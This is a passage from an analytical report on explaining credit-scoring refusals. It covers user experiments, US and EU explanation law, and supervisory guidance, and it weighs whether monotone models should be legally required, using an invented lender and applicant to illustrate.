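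| Decision | Judged correctly: control | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on a single input | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant inputs | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The more people knew about the algorithm's logic, the worse they were at noticing that the logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that knowing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule made sense. Yet people who knew more were also more confident. In the control group, 72% felt able to challenge a wrong decision, and the share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups.

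Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, close to the control group's average of 82%. But 94% of that group accepted the correct refusal, so people weren't simply siding with the applicant. The definition of an error is a weaker point. In the last two rows, the answer counted as right was whatever the researchers' own model predicted, and the applicants had incomes of £180,000 and £280,000, which made the refusals look odd, unlike most real ones.

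One question asked participants whether having more debt collection accounts raised or lowered the chance of approval. In the control group, whose explanation gave no directions, 86% answered correctly, and stating the directions added at most 2 percentage points. People evidently already expected the correct direction. That expectation is harmless when the model matches it, but the experiment included no model that ran the other way, so it can't show whether anyone would notice one.

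People also drop the "all else fixed" condition. In a second experiment, published in April (FCA, 2026), participants compared pairs of credit products. Many used the rule that a lower annual percentage rate (APR) means a lower total cost, and the FCA found that they had a poor understanding of how the repayment period affects that total. The rule is true for loans of the same size and length. But a hypothetical £1,000 loan repaid monthly over five years at 10% costs about £262 in interest, while the same loan over one year at 15% costs about £78.

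There is less evidence on counterfactual advice. In a loan-decision study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than people who saw lists of important inputs, though a few found going through the scenarios helpful. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) had 41 people judge such advice in realistic credit scenarios over two days, and concludes that the standard measures of a good counterfactual don't capture what users care about. Its proposed model of users' choices includes both the size of a change and whether they find it acceptable.

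These experiments all used hypothetical applications. Barocas and colleagues asked in 2019 for records of what refused applicants did next and which routes led to approval. Lenders are well placed to collect these records, since they keep the first application, the reasons they gave and any second application from the same person.

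## What the law requires, and whether it should require monotone models

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, and people in the European Union can ask for an explanation of an automated refusal. None of the rules below requires monotonicity, although some papers on credit scoring treat it as a supervisory requirement. A lender with a complex model needs to know whether an explanation has to describe the model that made the decision or can describe a simpler copy.

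### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has entitled refused applicants to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and the notice must either include the reasons or explain how to get them. The lender cannot give only a missed qualifying score as the reason.

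Under the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, in its text of August 2026, the reasons a lender gives for a decision based on a scoring system "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose a reason even if the applicant can't see what the factor, such as "age of automobile", has to do with repayment. So a lender can't drop a true reason from its letter just because the reason sounds perverse.

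It also makes surrogates risky. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Suppose the invented lender does this for Ana, using approved applicants whose estimates are within one point of the 15% cutoff. The result depends on which model the lender uses.

| Model used (invented figures) | Approved applicants within one point of the cutoff | How Ana differs | Reason in the letter |
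|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All have cards at their limit, and nine in ten have ordinary files | Her file is thin, and she uses slightly less of her limit | Thin file |
| Surrogate without an interaction | All have thin files and use 9% to 20% of their limits | She uses 90% | Utilisation |

When applied to the surrogate, an accepted method produces a letter that omits the main reason for the refusal. Under the commentary, lenders may choose how to select reasons, but the reasons have to come from the system that scored the applicant. A lender could still use a surrogate to find candidate reasons, as long as they are true of the real model.

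The commentary treats other substitutes the same way. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the score used the same factors. If the application falls into a grey band and an employee refuses it after review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes lenders that use a credit score disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if inquiries are one of them. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy the equal-credit rules, because they describe the bureau's score and the lender's decision may have depended on something else.

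A letter may name a factor without giving a direction, so a lender can comply without stating a monotone relation. An applicant who gets such a letter has to guess which way to move the factor, which fits badly with one of the law's purposes. American courts have described the notice as serving both consumer protection and education, and Congress expected people who knew the reasons to take steps to improve their credit.

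### The withdrawn circular

CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, applied these rules to machine learning. The bureau said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to explain. A lender that can't give accurate reasons may not use the algorithm, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

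The bureau wrote in an endnote that post-hoc explanations "approximate models", that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". So an approximation was acceptable if the lender could show it was accurate.

The endnote set no test of accuracy, and the choice of test matters. The invented lender's surrogate would match 98% of the lender's decisions but still get the direction of the relation wrong for everyone the lender refuses. A useful validation would check the reasons by changing the named input in the real model to see whether the estimate moves as the letter implies. The lender can do that however complex the model is, so the bureau was probably too pessimistic about less interpretable models.

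The endnote also put all post-hoc explanations in one category, although some involve no approximation. Ana's individual curve, for example, consists of the real model's outputs.

The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (National Consumer Law Center, 2022). The withdrawal did not permit lenders to give inaccurate reasons, because the Act, the regulation and the commentary, from which the circular had drawn its main conclusion, stayed in place. It did remove an official statement that complexity is no excuse, and the only one of these federal texts that dealt with the accuracy of approximations.

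### What bank supervisors expect

A paper that calls monotonicity a supervisory requirement is probably referring to model-risk guidance, the advice that bank supervisors give on building and checking models. The main American text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the two other federal banking agencies, replaced it. At the same time, one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the supervisor of national banks, rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

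The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* never mentions monotonicity. It mentions interpretability once, as one of several ways to check that a model's design is sound, along with comparing the model with others. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a boosted credit model but not to a chatbot asked to judge loan applications.

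A bank could offer a proven constraint as evidence of sound design. But the guidance also gives a reason to doubt constraints. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, the agencies recommend comparing its outputs with real outcomes to test that judgment, and a monotonicity constraint is expert judgment. If the invented lender made this comparison for thin files alone, it would find that default rates fall as utilisation rises, while its constrained estimates stay flat.

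In November 2026, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help the agency's examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations. It therefore cannot require monotone models. When a bank classifies a system's risk, it may consider explainability along with other factors, such as the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain, and that banks' existing legal duties still apply.

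Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework doesn't deal with models that reject creditworthy people for no clear reason. Its director of AI, Evan LeFlore, questioned whether a bank could call its processes credible when it can't explain its model's refusals, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group also called the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. This criticism has some merit because, in Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category or require a separate risk appetite for it, yet boards may set one.

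In a wider report, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse AI credit decision and for independent audits of lending models. American applicants already have a right to the reasons for such decisions, so the guarantee would add little unless it required more detail than Regulation B does. The audits would add more, since nobody outside the bank now routinely checks whether the reasons are true.

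Also in November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Monotonicity does not prevent this. A model in which longer employment never raises the estimated risk may still use employment as a proxy for a characteristic that the law forbids lenders to consider.

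Colorado will require banks to disclose data instead of reasons. From 1 January 2027, banks will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of inputs can't misstate the direction of an input's effect, because it doesn't give one. In the UK regulator's experiment, 92% of people who saw the data but not the algorithm's logic still spotted a refusal based on wrong data. The list would show Ana that the lender recorded 90% utilisation and a thin file, but it wouldn't stop her from drawing the usual wrong conclusion about her utilisation.

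### The one rule about the shape of a model

US law contains something close to a monotonicity constraint for age. Section 1002.6 of Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use an applicant's age as a predictor, but not to assign a negative value to the age of anyone 62 or over. Under the regulation's definition, the system must score these applicants at least as favourably on age as the most favoured younger group.

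This requirement is weaker than monotonicity, since the score can go up and down with age below 62. It still constrains the model, not the letter. It is also a rule about treatment, of the kind Wang and Gupta defend, and it binds even when the data show a different pattern. If risk is U-shaped in age, as Koklev notes it often is, a lender may have to ignore the rise in risk at older ages.

Checking compliance is easy in a points scorecard, where age has one row. In a boosted model, the effect of age can depend on income, file length and other variables, so an older applicant might do worse on age only in some combinations. The most natural way to exclude that is to impose a monotone constraint during fitting. The law therefore gives lenders a reason to use monotone functions, even though it doesn't mention them.

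### Europe: what would have changed the result

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer had failed an automated credit assessment.

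The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

The Court did not rule on surrogates, but a statement of this kind is about the procedure that produced the result. The invented lender's surrogate wrongly predicts that Ana would have been approved had she used 10% of her limit. Telling her so would misdescribe the procedure the lender applied, even if the surrogate matched it closely for other people. The lender can avoid the mistake by running its own model once more, so it has little excuse for relying on the surrogate.

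Such statements are shorter when the model is monotone, because the lender can give one threshold instead of a list of ranges. Under the original model, the lender would have to tell Ana that using her entire limit would have changed the result. Under the constrained model, the accurate statement would be that no change in her card use would have affected it.

This ruling matters to credit bureaus as well as lenders, because in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the Austrian case, the Court added that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The authority or court could then compare the explanation with the real model.

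Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right can apply where a human made the final decision, as at many of the banks the ECB surveyed. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 concerns the system's role in the actual decision, but its wording leaves more room for a loose summary than the Court's "procedure and principles actually applied".

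Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86, which grants the right, is in a different chapter from those requirements, so the right may not be postponed with them, although it depends on the same classification of systems.

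In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, with points that people can add up themselves to a total between 100 and 999. A points table like this describes the model exactly. Readers can see whether the points in each row run in one direction and work out the effect of any change, including one that affects several rows at once.

Even a full table covers only the bureau's part of the decision. A lender may combine the score with income and its own records, and sets its own cutoff. People can also see from a published table which entries in their record to alter, so the criteria that are easiest to alter may predict less well over time.

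### Constrain the model or explain it exactly

The main commercial dispute is over how lenders should handle a model too complex to read like a table. Equifax favors constraining the model so that the usual reasons are true. Zest AI, an American company that sells machine-learning models to lenders, argues for leaving the model complex and explaining it exactly. Its white paper *Model Explainability* (2025) presents Shapley-based methods as the only defensible way to produce such explanations.

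Zest AI argues against requiring "interpretable" models, a term it says has no agreed meaning. It says that even traditional models use dozens of inputs, many of them ratios, and that lenders already compute their reason codes by machine, so nobody in practice explains a refusal by looking at an equation. It adds that a large weight may have little effect if the input hardly varies between applicants. The company's main argument is that simpler models are less accurate, so lenders make more loans to people who can't repay or fewer to people who can. It also says that switching to its kind of model has in many cases raised approval rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% with no increase in default risk, but the white paper gives no data for this.

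These are reasonable objections to a rule that every model must be simple, such as the one Rudin has proposed for some uses. They are much weaker against a monotonicity requirement, because a monotone model need not be simple. A boosted model with monotonicity constraints can have thousands of trees and many interactions, and on Koklev's two largest consumer datasets the constraints reduced AUC by at most 0.2%.

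Zest AI distinguishes its methods from LIME, which fits a simpler model and explains that instead. Its own methods work directly on the lender's model, using exact Shapley values for trees and integrated gradients for neural networks. This answers the objection in the CFPB's endnote, because they don't use a substitute model. But an exact Shapley value doesn't show how the estimate would change if the input changed. Ana's +0.7 for utilisation is exact, yet lowering her utilisation would raise her estimate. Integrated gradients can also divide the same prediction differently from Shapley values, so a lender that accepted Zest AI's position would still have to choose between methods.

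The company's best evidence is a test that doesn't depend on the theory. It replaces the inputs behind a refused applicant's stated reason with values from approved borrowers, then runs the model again. In one example, Marie has a 58% estimated chance of default, and her main reason is recent delinquencies. Changing her five late payments in the last 30 days to none, and doing the same for the 60-day and 90-day counts, lowers the estimate to 27%. A reason passes if the score consistently improves and the reason drops out of the top of the list. For one real model, average improvements ranged from 15% for overdue collection accounts to 53% for credit limits.

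This test would catch the error about Ana. In the invented example, approved applicants use about half their limit on average. Replacing her utilisation with theirs would raise her average estimate from 15.5% to 17.5%, so "utilisation" would fail the test. A lender that ran the test on every letter, not just on a sample to validate the method, would remove many false reasons.

The published results are weaker evidence than the test could provide. They are averages for each reason, which can hide applicants whose scores got worse. Replacing any of a refused applicant's values with an approved applicant's will usually improve the score, so the table needed a comparison with inputs that the method did not list. The drop in rank is also weak evidence, because a method that compares people with typical values will attribute less to an input once its value is typical.

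The test can also reject true reasons. The invented applicant described earlier has both a bankruptcy and a debt in collection. Replacing either one alone leaves the estimate at 30%, so the test would reject both reasons. Zest AI criticises a common method, "drop one", for this inability to handle interactions, but its own validation test is a version of that method applied to groups of inputs.

The white paper also relies on a 2022 study by FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and Stanford researchers. The study found that some tools could reliably identify inputs related to a refusal, and that all the most faithful ones used some form of Shapley value. The best tool did equally well on simple and complex models, which supports Zest AI's argument that complexity need not prevent explanation. But some other uses of Shapley values did poorly, and the study did not use lenders' actual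 underwriting models. Identifying the right input is also easier than giving the right direction of its effect.

The companies in this dispute favour rules that suit their own products, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Zest AI reports more than 600 active models and took part in the FinRegLab study. Equifax sells a constrained network and has a patent on the technique, so it would benefit from a legal requirement to constrain models. Zest AI cites FICO's chief analytics officer among the advocates of interpretable models, and FICO sells the scores that Zest AI's models compete with. The bank Wells Fargo, whose researchers support monotone models explained with Shapley values, has applied for a patent on its method.

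### When a ban on complex models backfires

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents a theoretical model of a regulator whose aims differ somewhat from a lender's and who can learn only a limited amount about the lender's algorithm. The regulator decides whether to allow algorithms too complex to describe fully and, if so, which facts about them to examine. Blattner and Spiess also worked on the FinRegLab study.

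They show that restricting lenders to fully transparent models is inefficient if the lender's aims are close enough to the regulator's and complex models predict sufficiently better. If the aims are far apart, the freedom that a complex model gives the lender may do more harm than the extra accuracy does good.

Allowing complex models is not enough by itself. A regulator who asks for a general summary of a model's average behaviour will usually get a poor result, because a lender can satisfy the summary and still misbehave in ways it doesn't cover. The regulator does better to ask for an explanation of whatever the lender has a reason to get wrong, such as refusing too many good borrowers or treating racial groups differently. An application to consumer lending data supports this, with complex models under targeted oversight outperforming simple transparent ones for both lender and regulator.

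The invented lender shows how a rule requiring simple models could backfire. Suppose the law forced it to replace its model with the formula that has no interaction. Everyone could read the formula, and it is monotone in utilisation. With the 15% cutoff, the lender would approve thin-file applicants who use up to 20% of their limit. These are the riskiest thin-file applicants, with a true risk of 19% to 20%. It would refuse Ana, whose true risk is 15.5%.

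A regulator who asked for the model's average slope in utilisation would get +8.5 and see nothing odd, but would get −5 by asking for the slope among people the lender refuses.

This research concerns how efficiently lenders allocate credit. A lender could do that well and still send misleading refusal letters, so the results are a good argument against banning complex models but don't settle how to regulate the reasons lenders give for refusals. A monotonicity constraint is a middle option between banning complex models and leaving them unrestricted, since it fixes one property of a model and otherwise lets it be as complex as the lender likes.

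### Should the law require it?

If the law required all credit-scoring models to be monotone, statements such as "high utilisation raises your risk" would never be the opposite of the truth for any applicant. The requirement would also prevent absurd results, such as an applicant who could get approved only by earning less. The loss of accuracy looks small for large consumer datasets.

A legislator requiring monotone models would have to specify which inputs to constrain and in which directions. This is easy for some inputs but not for credit limits. Koklev and Hall constrained credit limits in opposite directions on the same Taiwanese accounts, and both models are monotone. Both would comply with a law that let lenders choose the directions, but legislators who set the directions themselves would sometimes get them wrong. For example, Fair Isaac's own data contradict the usual direction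 at zero card balances.

A constraint in the wrong direction can also harm applicants. At the invented cutoff of 16%, the constraint alone would turn Ana's approval into a refusal. This is most likely to happen to people in small groups whose records look unusual, and errors on them would barely change the model's overall accuracy.

Lenders could also meet the letter of a monotonicity requirement but not its purpose, because it applies to inputs and lenders define the inputs. For example, a model can be monotone in the six-month rise in utilisation and still reward someone for having owed more six months ago. A rule about behaviour, such as "paying a debt earlier must never worsen your score", would be harder to get round but also much harder to test, because one payment changes many inputs.

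A narrower rule seems better. Any direction a lender states or implies should hold in the deciding model for the person who receives the letter. The lender can check this by tracing the person's individual curve for each reason. With four reasons and 100 values each, that takes 400 runs of the model, which is very little computing for most scoring models. A proven monotone constraint would be one way to comply and would make the check unnecessary for the inputs it covers. Lenders with good evidence of a real reversal could keep it if they were prepared to explain it.

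On its own, this rule would encourage lenders to say less, since Regulation B lets them name a factor without explaining it. It would need a companion duty to tell applicants something about what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested. Lenders would then have to either defend a sentence like "you use too little of your card" or constrain the model so that they never have to write it. Many would choose the constraint, and some, like the invented lender, would lose a real pattern by doing so. But each lender would make that choice for each input using its own records, which is better than a statute making it for everyone.

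There is still a case for requiring a few directions by law, where the objection to a reversal is moral rather than statistical. The rule on age is a precedent. Leaving a debt overdue for another month should never improve a borrower's score, whatever the data show, and almost nobody would defend a model in which it did. Each requirement would have to be defined in terms of the borrower's record, so that lenders couldn't avoid it by choosing different inputs.

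Someone must be able to check whether a lender follows any of these rules. Ana can't, because she sees one decision and not the model. An outside tester can prove a violation but not compliance. A supervisor or auditor with access to the model can prove either by inspecting the constraints and rerunning a sample of refusals, and could start with the refusals.
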